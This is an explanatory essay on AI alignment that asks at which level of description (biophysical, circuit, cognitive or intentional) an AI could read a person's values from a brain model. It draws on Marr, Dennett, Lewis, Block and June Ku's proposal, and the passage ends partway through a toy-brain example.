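# Choosing the level of description at which values are read from a brain

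## Levels of description and what it means to read values from a brain

AI alignment tries to make artificial intelligence systems act on goals people would endorse. In one family of proposals, a programmer gives the AI a causal model of a human brain rather than a list of human values. The model specifies the brain's parts and how the state of each depends on the states of others. The AI searches the model for the decision algorithm that the brain runs, which is a formal procedure with belief-like and preference-like states that turns inputs into choices. It then takes the preferences in that algorithm as the person's values and serves them. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, June Ku wrote one such proposal as computer code, assuming unlimited computing power and a complete low-level model of the world and the adult brains in it.

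That supposition removes the engineering difficulties but leaves a philosophical one. A low-level causal model contains only causal states, and preferences belong to a higher level of description. A level of description is a vocabulary and a degree of detail for stating a system's states and laws. The AI has to move from the low-level description to a higher one, and more than one is available. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, gives the example of an ordinary computer, which can be described by its logic gates, its machine-language program, the Lisp program running on top of that, or the accounting task it performs. All of these descriptions are true at once. Asked which procedure the computer runs, the machine-language programmer and the Lisp programmer will give different answers, and both will be right.

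A designer can choose the level of description in advance, for example by directing the AI to the firing rates of one population of neurons. Or the designer can give the AI a criterion for choosing among candidate algorithms and let it search. The criterion then determines the level, even if nobody saw it as a choice of level.

Even the finest description, which leaves nothing out, doesn't remove the need to choose a level, because a description can contain a fact and still make it very hard to find. The neuroscientist David Marr illustrates this with numerals in *Vision* (1982). Writing a number as 37 shows its decomposition into powers of ten, while writing it as 100101 shows its powers of two. Each notation specifies the whole number but makes some facts about it harder to see. A complete list of ion concentrations would obscure a person's preferences in roughly the same way, but to a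 much greater degree.

### Marr's cash register

Marr held that understanding an information-processing system requires answering three kinds of question about it, and he used a supermarket cash register to explain them.

The computational level concerns what the device does and why. The cash register adds prices, rather than multiplying them, because of what people accept as a proper way of combining prices. Buying nothing costs nothing. The total stays the same if the goods are reordered, or split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Marr calls it a theorem that these conditions define addition, which is slightly too strong. They are the conditions for a commutative group, and other operations meet them. A register that cubed the prices, summed the cubes and took the cube root would satisfy all four, yet it would charge about 4.50 for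 two items priced at 3 and 4. Excluding it requires a further condition, for instance that raising an item's price by a penny raises the bill by a penny. This gap won't mislead anyone about cash registers, but it is a real hazard with a brain, where the function is unknown and a plausible account of the purpose can fit several functions.

The algorithmic level describes how the computation is done. It specifies a representation for the numbers and a procedure that works on it, such as Arabic numerals and the school method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. Binary numerals would need different steps but give the same total. The implementation level describes the physical form of the representation and procedure, such as notched wheels or transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register, and two programmers once built a machine out of wooden Tinkertoys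 that played perfect tic-tac-toe. The three levels constrain one another only loosely.

Marr gave priority to the top level. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, without aerodynamics. McClamrock similarly argues that an investigator who thought the heart was a noisemaker would measure the resonant frequencies of its chambers. If they are right, an AI with a perfect map of the neurons would still need some idea of what problem a brain solves before it could tell which of the neurons' properties belong to a decision procedure and which are noise.

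A reader might expect to find values in the "why" half of the computational level. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that one answers the "why" question by looking outside the mechanism, at the environment and the tasks it sets. The cash register fits their reading, because its reason for adding lies in the practice of shopping and the register itself contains no preference for a fair bill.

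### Dennett's chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) had earlier distinguished three stances an observer can take to predict what a system will do. His example is a chess-playing computer.

An observer taking the physical stance predicts a chess computer's moves from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice, though it is the only stance from which one can predict a breakdown. In the design stance, the observer ignores the physics, assumes that each functional part does its job, and follows the program through to the move. In the intentional stance, the observer ignores the program as well, credits the machine with goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and information about the board, and works out the most rational move given both. These predictions assume a good design and fail if the design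 is poor. Dennett thought they were the only kind a human opponent could make against the best machines of 1971.

He treated the choice of stance as practical. Someone playing against a chess computer takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning it takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance, all without contradicting one another. Calling the computer an intentional system commits us only to the usefulness of ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not to its really having them, though he later argued that the patterns these ascriptions track are real. This poses no problem for prediction, because all three stances, when they work, lead to the same chess move. But reading values requires identifying a goal, and only the intentional stance describes the goal as the machine's own. An opponent adopts that stance because it helps them avoid losing, which is no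 reason to think that anyone ought to serve the goals it ascribes.

Goals also can't be ascribed independently of beliefs. Dennett concedes that we ascribe desires in light of beliefs and vice versa, and that the only independent constraints on both are the creature's survival needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that evolution designed it well.

### Four levels for a brain

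For a brain, four levels of description matter most to the proposals for reading values.

| Level | A state | A law | A value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biophysical | Membrane voltages, ion concentrations, open and closed channels | The physics and chemistry of ion flow | No term for it; at most a tendency of the physical system towards some states |
| Circuit | Firing rates of populations of neurons, strengths of their connections | How activity in one population excites or inhibits another | A signal, such as a firing rate that rises with the worth of an option |
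| Cognitive | Variables in a procedure, such as the estimated payoff of each option | The steps of the procedure | The quantity the procedure assigns to outcomes and uses in choosing |
| Intentional | The beliefs and desires of the whole person | People do what would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true | What the person wants or cares about |

The biophysical level corresponds to Dennett's physical stance and the intentional level to his intentional stance. The circuit and cognitive levels both fall under his design stance. Dennett held that an observer can take this stance at several levels of detail, treating strategy-generators, multipliers or transistors as the smallest parts.

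Marr's three levels fit less well. The cognitive level is close to his algorithmic level, and the two lowest levels both concern implementation. But his levels are, as Bechtel and Shagrir put it, levels of analysis, not of organization. The philosopher Carl Craver explains the difference in *Levels* (2015). We can say that the register adds, that it carries digits, or that its transistors switch, and each time we are describing the same whole device. With levels of organization, the things at one level are parts of the things at the next. An ion channel is part of a neuron, which is part of a circuit, which is part of a brain.

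The relation between part and whole supports different inferences from the relation between levels of analysis. A pile of sand can grow heavier while a given grain in it stays the same, so facts about a part don't settle facts about the whole. But if a device's surroundings are held constant, what the whole device computes cannot change unless its hardware changes. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. A complete biophysical model of a whole brain therefore fixes what its circuits do and which procedures they carry out, while a perfect recording from one region fixes much less, however detailed it is. An AI with that recording might find a value signal but be unable to tell what the rest of the brain does with it.

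The surroundings can change the computation while the steps stay the same. Craver's example is a device that subtracts. Since log(*a*/*b*) = log *a* − log *b*, the device performs division if its inputs stand for logarithms, and inspecting the subtraction won't reveal whether they do. Similarly, a model of a brain that leaves out its surroundings might show that some internal quantity drives choice without showing what that quantity stands for in the world.

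McClamrock traces the trouble to a confusion in Marr's scheme. Moving up from algorithm to computation coarsens the grain, and it also brings in context by replacing talk of symbols with talk of the numbers they stand for. Either change can occur without the other. The number of grains of organization in a brain is an empirical matter, and McClamrock sees no reason to expect three. (In 1976 Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had counted four levels, with a layer of mechanisms between algorithm and hardware.) On McClamrock's reconstruction, one can ask about structure, function in context and implementation at every grain the system has.

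At the computational level, even one part of an agent can have a goal. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies the three questions to DQN, a program that learns to play Atari video games. DQN's computational-level goal is to maximize reward. Its algorithm is a form of Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action, and its implementation includes a neural network that processes the screen image. The paper then applies the same questions to the visual part of that network, whose computational-level goal is to turn images into a compact representation that stays the same when objects shift position. Helping the visual part meet that goal would not amount to serving the agent. Likewise, identifying what a brain circuit computes and why does not yet identify anything the person wants.

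The intentional and computational levels are close, but one should not equate them. McClamrock lines up the "semantic (or intentional)" level of the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn with Marr's top level, the computational one. Bechtel and Shagrir describe a network in the brainstem that converts signals for eye velocity into signals for eye position. It computes an integral because position is the integral of velocity. This is a complete computational-level explanation of what the network does and why, and it does not involve any desires.

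### The blue-minimizing robot

A simple case makes it easier to see where a value enters. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser. Its entire program is to roll forward, sweep the camera across the scene, average the colour values of the pixels, and, if the blue component passes a threshold, stop and fire at the corresponding part of the world before moving on.

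All four levels apply to this robot, with electronics in place of tissue. At the bottom level, light frees charge in a sensor and voltages change. One level up, components pass signals to one another, and a high signal on one line switches on the laser. The cognitive description has a variable *b* for the blue reading, a threshold *t*, and the rule "fire if *b* > *t*". At the top level, an observer who watches blue objects explode will naturally conclude that the robot wants less blue in the world. A quantity like the amount of blue in the world occurs only at this level. The cognitive rule concerns a camera reading, and no part of the program counts blue objects or compares futures with more or fewer of them.

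As long as blue things cause blue readings, the top description predicts the robot's behaviour well. Alexander then breaks that connection in two ways. First, he puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. The robot fires through the hologram repeatedly but never at the projector, even though destroying the projector would reduce the blue. Next, he fits the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow objects register as blue. The robot now destroys yellow objects and rolls past blue ones, without trying to resist the lens or correct for it.

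The three lower descriptions still hold with the lens on, because only the light reaching the sensor changes and everything after that follows the same laws. The claim about what the robot wants no longer clearly holds, because the robot's behaviour fits several readings. If the robot still wants less blue and mistakes the yellow objects for blue ones, an AI instructed to serve it would take off the lens. If it now wants less yellow, the AI would hunt down yellow objects. If it only ever wanted fewer things that register as blue, the AI might simply cover the camera.

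Alexander rejects all such repairs as overfitting. He concludes that the robot minimizes nothing and only executes its program. Attributing the goal to the robot is "a confusion of levels", because the goal belonged to whoever built it, perhaps a government department whose enemies wore blue uniforms. As with the cash register, the good explanation of why the device does what it does is about other people. He also imagines the robot with a human-level intelligence in a side module that can observe the robot's actions but cannot read its code. The module decides that it is on a mission against blue, notices after the lens goes on that it is shooting yellow things, and is horrified to find itself still shooting. This makes it hard to maintain that the robot is acting on a mistaken belief, unless one holds that the beliefs that count are the firing routine's rather than the module's.

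His verdict depends on the program, though, not the behaviour. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai describes a second robot that acts in the same way but runs a different program. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that a shot will change the colour of a blue cell, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. This robot does have a preference at the cognitive level, and the lens changes only which objects the blue cells correspond to. Someone observing behaviour would therefore ascribe the same desire to both robots, while someone reading their algorithms would find a preference only in the second. But that preference is about cells in a grid, and as Wei Dai points out, the world is not a grid of cells with intrinsic colours. So even reading all of the second robot's code leaves it unclear what the robot "actually wants" from the real world.

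Values are harder to read from a human brain than from either robot, though in one respect the human case is more promising. As another commenter on the post observes, we can ask people what they want, and they may say they would defer to a wiser version of themselves. That answer is further evidence, but it also has to be interpreted at some level of description.

At which level should an AI read a person's values? Would reading them at another level produce different values, as it did with the robots, or do the descriptions of a human brain agree so well that the choice hardly matters? If they disagree, what could justify choosing one over the others? Cognitive science has no settled answer. Colombo and Knauff (2020), in *Editors' Review and Introduction*, list as one of the field's key questions whether any level of explanation is privileged. Even if one is, the level that best explains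 what a person does need not be the level whose preferences an AI ought to satisfy.

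## Reading values at the intentional level

When a daughter asks what her father would have wanted done with his house, she is asking about him as a person, including what he cared about, what he knew and what he would have chosen. The view that values belong to the whole person starts naturally from questions like this. On this view, a person's desires are whatever makes the best overall sense of their conduct in their circumstances. The brain is evidence of those desires, as a diary or a witness's account would be. A scan might show that the father was confused when he signed his will, but not that he valued something that made no difference to how he lived, spoke or would have chosen.

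### Dennett's procedure and the test of a real pattern

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett described how an interpreter taking the intentional stance should ascribe beliefs and desires. The interpreter first works out what the subject ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. In practice, this means assuming that it believes the relevant truths its experience has made available. Next, the interpreter works out what it ought to desire, starting with survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and adding whatever it would see as a means to these. Finally, the interpreter adds false beliefs and unusual desires as exceptions, explaining how the subject acquired each one.

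Astrologers also have a procedure for describing people, so we need a test to distinguish real patterns from ones that interpreters invent. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, drew one from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, which says that a series is random if nothing shorter than a complete listing will reproduce it. A pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the complete listing, whether or not anyone has found that description.

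Dennett's example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which gives five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A sender could instead state the rule in 60 bits, the number of wrong dots in 10 bits, and the position of each wrong dot in 10 bits. With 1 per cent noise there are 9 wrong dots and the message takes 160 bits, so the bars are real by a wide margin. With 10 per cent noise there are 90 wrong dots and the message takes 970 bits, which is longer than the full listing, although anyone can still see the bars.

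This code wastes bits by recording the order of the wrong dots, when only their positions matter. A sender could instead number every possible set of 90 dots and send the number of the right set, which takes about 418 bits and brings the total to about 488. The same method gives about 795 bits at 25 per cent noise and about 965 at 50 per cent, where the bars have vanished. An interpreter who uses a poor code will therefore miss patterns, and one who finds no values in a person's conduct may have looked for them in the wrong terms.

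Dennett extends his argument from patterns of dots to minds with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to one fixed rule about their eight neighbours. In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer out of these cells and have it play chess. The grid would be enormous, with about 10 trillion cells for one self-reproducing version. As with Dennett's earlier chess computer, an observer could predict what the cells will do by working out the best move for White. This would take far less effort than applying the rule to every cell, but the prediction might be wrong. The chess player would be no less real a pattern if the observer knew everything about the cells. The same would be true of a person whose brain an AI had modelled down to every ion channel.

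The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a stricter condition. He held that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern we see in behavior matches a cleaner pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett answered with a second set of pictures, which he made without a template by repeatedly sharpening the contrast of blurred clusters of dots until bars with fairly hard edges appeared. He argued that it can be rational to describe both sets as bars and ignore how each was made. Likewise, someone's wish to be a good father could be real without being stored as a distinct structure anywhere in their brain.

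This tolerance becomes a problem when equally reliable readings conflict. Dennett imagines two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who read a woman called Ella differently but equally reliably. Brown's reading implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. Even if she does, Jones can count his error as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett allows that a closer look at the details in her last moments would favour Brown's prediction, but says this means dropping to a lower stance. Both patterns may be real, with no deeper fact to decide between them. People placing bets can tolerate this because they can absorb a loss and carry on, but an AI charged with Ella's welfare has to act on one reading, and ignoring the lower-level evidence would be reckless.

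### Lewis's problem of Karl

David Lewis hoped for more determinate answers. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, but nothing else about him in particular. These facts include how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in him, his physical history, and how all these depend causally on one another. From them, we must work out his beliefs and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and the meanings of his sentences. Ku's proposal has a similar starting point. Lewis wanted to know what makes an answer correct, and cared little whether anyone could compute it.

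His six constraints come from what he called our general theory of persons, a set of platitudes about how beliefs, desires, meanings, evidence and behaviour normally fit together.

| Constraint | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, by our lights, allowing for his evidence and training | A Karl who ignores his evidence, or whose basic values differ wildly from ours with nothing in his history to explain it |
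| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his bodily movements, ideally by making each one the option with the highest expected utility | A Karl who raises his arm while believing and desiring nothing that favours raising it |
| Truthfulness | His attitudes fit a shared practice of speaking truthfully in his language | A translation on which "lion!" means that a lion is present, though speakers don't care whether one is |
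| Generativity | Finitely many rules, preferably simple and uniform, give the meanings of his sentences | A translation manual with a separate, arbitrary entry for every sentence |
| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say | A secret creed that he would never voice, when he has no reason for secrecy |
| Triangle | He believes or desires a thing to the same degree whichever language expresses it | A Karl who wants rain in our language and doesn't want it in his own |

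The platitudes also give the best argument for staying at the intentional level. According to Lewis, they implicitly define belief and desire, so a theory that brought in esoteric scientific findings would no longer be about belief and desire. Suppose a neuroscientist announced that Karl's deepest desire was for something he had never pursued, mentioned, missed or enjoyed. On Lewis's account, what she had found in Karl's brain would not be a desire.

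Rationalization alone would leave a person's beliefs and desires largely undetermined. If Karl snatches his hand from a stove, he may want to avoid a burn and believe the stove is hot, or he may want a burn and believe that snatching his hand away will give him one. Charity rules out the second reading. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that, without some such assumption, the same problem arises generally for agents who may plan badly.

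But Charity also brings in the interpreter's values. A crude version would attribute our own desires to Karl. Lewis's improved version requires only that some common set of basic values would yield approximately our desires given our beliefs, and approximately Karl's given his. Lewis allows for approximation because training can change basic values too, for instance by teaching someone to like raw eel. When the interpreter is an AI, "our" values are presumably its designers'. If a hermit's conduct were ambiguous, such an AI would lean towards reading him as lonely. Lewis's defence is that we have no better opinion to go by than our own. That is reasonable for a philosopher interpreting Karl, but less reassuring for a hermit being interpreted by an AI.

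Lewis also considers a method, adapted from the philosopher Donald Davidson, that relies heavily on what Karl is disposed to say. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's attitudes first, from all his behaviour and his history of evidence, and then the meanings of his words. Karl's answer when asked what he values would then be one more piece of behaviour for his attitudes to explain, and would carry no special weight over what he does when nobody is asking.

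Lewis accepted that when no solution fits every constraint, several compromises may be equally good, and he suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he refused to believe that two solutions could both fit perfectly and still disagree about what Karl wants. If someone proved they could, he wrote, that would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. Dennett's Ella doesn't refute him, because neither reading of her fits perfectly. But her case suggests that no solution fits most people perfectly, and if so, Lewis's view about perfect solutions will settle few real cases.

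### Preference as choice

Economists often work with a stricter version of the view, in which preferring *A* to *B* just is being disposed to choose *A* over *B*. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this practice in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argued against neuroeconomics, whose supporters wanted to test economic models with physiological and psychological evidence, and to judge welfare by "true utility", which tracks what makes people happy, instead of the utility that governs choice.

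Gul and Pesendorfer reply that brain evidence can suggest a new economic theory but has no further role after that. If the theory predicts different choices from the old one, choice data can test it, and if it doesn't, it makes no substantive change. For example, they argue that risk aversion, a measure of how much expected gain a person will give up for certainty, can be identified only from choices and not by any physical examination.

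The dilemma works if a theory's only content is its predictions about choice, which neuroeconomists deny. A commentator at Econlib (2006) made a similar complaint. He granted that findings in one field can't contradict another field that is about something else, but thought Gul and Pesendorfer came close to making economics a separate subject by definition. The definition may be a convenient rule for economists, but it gives an AI no reason to think that choices, defined this way, are what it should serve.

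It also leaves out beliefs, which Dennett and Lewis both keep. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can. Prior evidence that he hates anchovies supports the second reading, and an interpreter who ascribes beliefs along with desires can use that evidence. An economist could respond by offering Ben the cans again with clearer labels and going by the new choice. But this gives priority to choices made with correct beliefs, and the economist can't tell from the choices alone which beliefs were correct.

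### Agents and devices

An AI would need these ideas in a form it could calculate with. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, supplied one by treating the intentional stance as a statistical hypothesis. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs and past outputs directly to the next output. An "agent" is a system that chooses outputs to maximize some utility function, with occasional mistakes. Given a record of what a system received and did, an observer computes

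*D* = Σ *w*(*d*) · *P*(outputs | inputs, *d*), summed over device rules *d*,

*G* = Σ *w*(*u*) · *P*(outputs | inputs, *u*), summed over goals *u*,

*P*(agent | record) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

The weights *w* represent how plausible the observer found each rule or goal beforehand, and the last line assumes that agents and devices are equally likely at the start. The same calculation gives a probability for each goal, so it can be used to read values as well as to detect agents.

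In the experiments, a triangle moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons are the only possible goals. A device rule is a table with 24 entries, one for each combination of the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. When the triangle runs in circles, the device hypothesis is strongly favoured. When it goes straight to the magenta balloon, its path is about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis, so the probability that it is an agent is about 99.9 per cent. Even a triangle that takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away counts as an agent, because that balloon is so hard to reach with any simple reactive rule.

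A less favorable result comes from a triangle that heads for the magenta balloon and then, halfway through, turns toward the green one. The negative log likelihood, which is lower for a better explanation, is about 64 for a device, about 92 for an agent with one fixed goal, and about 30 for an agent that can switch goals. The same path therefore strongly indicates a device or an agent, depending on whether the observer allowed for changes of goal beforehand. People often change their goals, and the formula doesn't specify how readily an interpreter should assume that they have.

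Allowing richer devices causes another difficulty. A programming language general enough to describe every device can also describe one that simulates an agent, using a fixed amount of extra code. However goal-directed a system looks, the length of that extra code therefore limits how strongly the agent hypothesis can be favored over the device hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing device programs for their running time, which reduces the problem but gives the observer another choice to make.

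*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the method has been tried only in small gridworlds. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) casts doubt on whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents this way even in principle, since the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. Orseau and colleagues could accept much of this, because they say that every physical system admits both descriptions and that their probability is subjective. Like Dennett's stances, their view leaves open whose goals anyone ought to serve.

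### Values that nobody has displayed

Most of what people care about never shows in their choices. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had to run away from one. If an AI had to learn every such value from behaviour, the intentional level would yield only a small sample of a person's values, and that sample would be least useful for new technologies and unprecedented disasters.

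De Font-Reaulx argues that values support one another, so an interpreter can infer the unseen ones from the seen. Miriam values being vaccinated against flu because she values not having flu. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*),

where *r*(*o*) is its value for its own sake and each Impact term is the difference that *o* makes, by the person's own lights, to the expected value of some further outcome *x*. Suppose Miriam puts flu at −100 and its absence at 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The impact is −2 − (−10) = 8. If she puts the sore arm at −3, being vaccinated is worth 5 to her. If she comes to believe that she is immune, the impact falls to zero and she should stay at home.

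An ordinary utility function would record only the 5, and would assign the same preference to Miriam and a neighbour who goes for the free biscuits. Their preferences will differ as soon as the clinic runs out of biscuits. De Font-Reaulx concludes that learning what people value requires learning why they value it. He thinks the widespread belief that human values are irreducibly complex is false, because we are good at predicting what strangers want. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want scorpions in the bedroom.

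The scorpion is an easy case because almost everyone shares the basic value behind it. The harder task is identifying *r*, the things people value for their own sake, because that is where people differ most. Working backwards from behaviour to these values is also less secure than working forwards from them, since a visit to the clinic could reflect a fear of flu or a rule at work. Values inferred with the formula can also depend on a person's mistaken beliefs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone to smoke if they value smoking only because they think it harmless. Still, he has removed one reason for leaving the intentional level, since an interpreter may be able to infer values that a person has never displayed.

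### Block's lookup table

All these methods can use facts about the brain, but none of them, as described so far, requires a person to have any particular internal organization. The philosopher Ned Block attacked views of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within a fixed time, say an hour. Their machine stores the list. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as an intelligent person for the full hour. Block judged that the machine has no intelligence of its own and that the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

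The objection carries over to values. The programmers could write the machine's lines as a woman devoted to her grandchildren would, so that it types questions about them, worries about them and offers in exchange for a visit. Its typed choices would be as consistent as hers, so if preference is defined as choice, it would have her preferences. The pattern would also be real by Dennett's test, since "she adores her grandchildren" compresses an enormous number of lines. The calculation of Orseau and colleagues would give the wrong answer with near certainty. The machine is a device of the same kind as their 24-entry tables, but its description is vastly longer, so an observer who gives long descriptions little weight in advance would conclude that it was an agent.

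One reply is that the table would be too large for anyone to build. If a person could make just 20 different remarks at each of 30 turns, it would need about 10³⁹ conversations. Anything the size of a head that talks this well must therefore be generating its replies in some more efficient way. That is true, so behaviour remains good evidence about human beings. But Block was asking what intelligence consists in, and a machine that is possible in principle is enough to address that question. The reply also involves a concession, because it treats behaviour as evidence of a process inside, whereas on the intentional view the process inside is evidence about behaviour.

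A defender of Dennett could instead accept that the pattern in the machine's lines is real and deny that this is surprising. Readers of a long series of novels can often predict what a character will do by ascribing desires to him. Yet nobody thinks the character is someone whose desires need satisfying, and the same seems true of the machine. An AI then can't tell whose values count by checking whether they are real in Dennett's sense, because that standard is too easy to meet.

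Lewis has a better answer, though it requires him to give up the pure form of the view. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he says that the beliefs he means are "in the head", and that brain states and their causal roles determine them. The correct scheme of interpretation assigns attitudes to physical states, and it must do well across a whole kind of creature, at different times and in circumstances that never arose. The lookup machine does poorly by this standard because its only relevant state is its place in the list, and no part of that state plays the role of a love for grandchildren that persists while the conversation moves on.

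The same rule changes what an interpreter should conclude about human beings. Lewis draws a comparison with a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17. In one defective machine that state no longer does its usual job, but it still means the same thing because of what it does in the others. Likewise, if Karl is in a state that amounts to a desire for fame in most people, he might desire fame even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that desire. An AI that studied only Karl's behaviour would miss this desire, but a brain scan could reveal it and so do more than corroborate an interpretation of his behaviour.

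Anyone who answers Block in this way has to decide how much internal organization to require. It may be enough for a person's actions to come from something more connected than a list. Most of the brain's details would then be only evidence again. But if every desire needs a state with its own causal role, an interpreter can't be sure they have found a desire without knowing something about the procedure the brain carries out.

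## Reading values at the cognitive level

A chess program that looks a few moves ahead computes a number for each position it considers and plays towards the position with the highest number. If a programmer edits the code so that a bishop counts for more than a rook, the program will start giving up rooks for bishops. We can find out what the program is aiming for without interpreting its games charitably, because the number is part of its computation and has a definite role in choosing its moves.

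On the view that values belong at the cognitive level, people are enough like such programs for the same method to work on them. A person's values are the quantities that the brain's own procedure assigns to outcomes and uses in choosing. Block's conversation machine and Alexander's blue-minimizing robot have no such quantities, but Wei Dai's second robot does. The view therefore classifies these cases as most people would, and explains why they differ. It also allows for mistakes, because the procedure can show what someone was trying to do even when the result is wrong. For example, a teacher who sees a pupil's working as well as her wrong total may find that she was adding and forgot to carry.

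### Alice at the poker table

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, illustrate the advantage with a hand of Texas Hold'em. The shared cards include two tens and a king, and Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat it only with the other two tens, one of the 990 pairs he could be holding, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and then the hand ends and the winner takes the money.

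Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, think a big win would flatter him, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two goals are exact opposites for this hand, but either makes calling rational given a suitable belief. The program her brain runs would show which goal she has. If she wants the money, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants Bob, it estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

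Armstrong and Mindermann concede in a footnote that, with a human Alice, we could tell in practice whether she wanted money or love by watching her in other situations, such as a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. If she knew they were weak, she would call if she wanted money and fold if she wanted love. They add that we make many normative assumptions whenever we read one another this way. The single hand therefore shows only that one action gives little evidence of a person's motive.

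Their main argument applies even to an observer who knows everything a person would ever do. Suppose a planner *p* turns a reward function *R* into a policy, and let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). For example, an Alice who wants to lose money at poker but always picks the worst way to do it will play every hand exactly like an Alice who wants to win money and always picks the best way. If there is a fact about which Alice she is, watching more poker won't reveal it, and the obvious place to look is the procedure she uses to choose her plays.

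Reading values from a brain is harder than the example suggests, because neurons don't have names. Alice's two programs are easy to read only because someone gave their variables helpful names. A quantity in her brain that rises when she holds good cards might represent hope of winning or fear of it. Armstrong and Mindermann recognize this as the old problem of symbol grounding, or what the symbols inside an agent stand for. June Ku's proposal is an unusually detailed attempt to assign the names by rule.

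### Ku's search for a decision algorithm

In *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* (2021), Ku combines David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Ku holds that a physical state really is a belief or a desire when it plays the right role, which the two accounts help to specify. Ku thus disagrees with Charlie Steiner's suggestion that preferences belong to our model of a person. Ku's earlier *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) sets out the procedure step by step.

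Ku's method begins by representing the brain as a causal Markov model, which consists of the brain's possible states and a transition function that takes each state to the next. This model generates a causal model in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, so it also covers what would have happened if some part of the brain had been in a different state. Ku's search uses the brain's responses to all possible inputs, which a recording of what the brain actually did would not include.

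The search is for something with the mathematical form of a decision algorithm. In Ku's version, the algorithm has credences (degrees of belief) and utility functions of two orders. A first-order function guides decisions about what to do, such as whether to have a cigarette. A higher-order function guides decisions about what to value or how to decide, such as whether to go on caring about cigarettes.

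An implementation function *f* connects the two by mapping each brain state to a decision state. If *T* is the brain's transition function and *D* is the algorithm's, then for every brain state *b*,

*f*(*T*(*b*)) = *D*(*f*(*b*)).

Letting the brain take a step and then mapping the result must give the same answer as mapping first and then letting the algorithm take a step.

A toy brain shows what this condition excludes. It has three switches, each on (1) or off (0), so it has eight possible states. It belongs to an animal that lives beside a dispenser, which offers a pellet at every other tick of a clock. Switch H is on when the animal is low on energy, and switch F is on when a pellet is in view. If both are on, the animal eats and H is off at the next tick. Otherwise, H is on at the next tick. F is on at every other tick, when the dispenser offers a pellet. The third switch, K, flips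 whenever H is on and affects nothing else.

| State now (H, F, K) | Next state | Grouped by H and F | Grouped by H alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 110 | 00 → 11 | 0 → 1 |
| 001 | 111 | 00 → 11 | 0 → 1 |
| 010 | 100 | 01 → 10 | 0 → 1 |
| 011 | 101 | 01 → 10 | 0 → 1 |
| 100 | 111 | 10 → 11 | 1 → 1 |
| 101 | 110 | 10 → 11 | 1 → 1 |
| 110 | 001 | 11 → 00 | 1 → 0 |
| 111 | 000 | 11 → 00 | 1 → 0 |

Grouping by H and F puts the eight states into four pairs, and both members of a pair always move to the same pair. In state 110, for example, the animal is hungry and sees a pellet. Mapping this state to its H and F values gives 11, which the four-state rule takes to 00. Stepping the full state forward first gives 001, which also maps to 00. The condition also holds for the other seven states.

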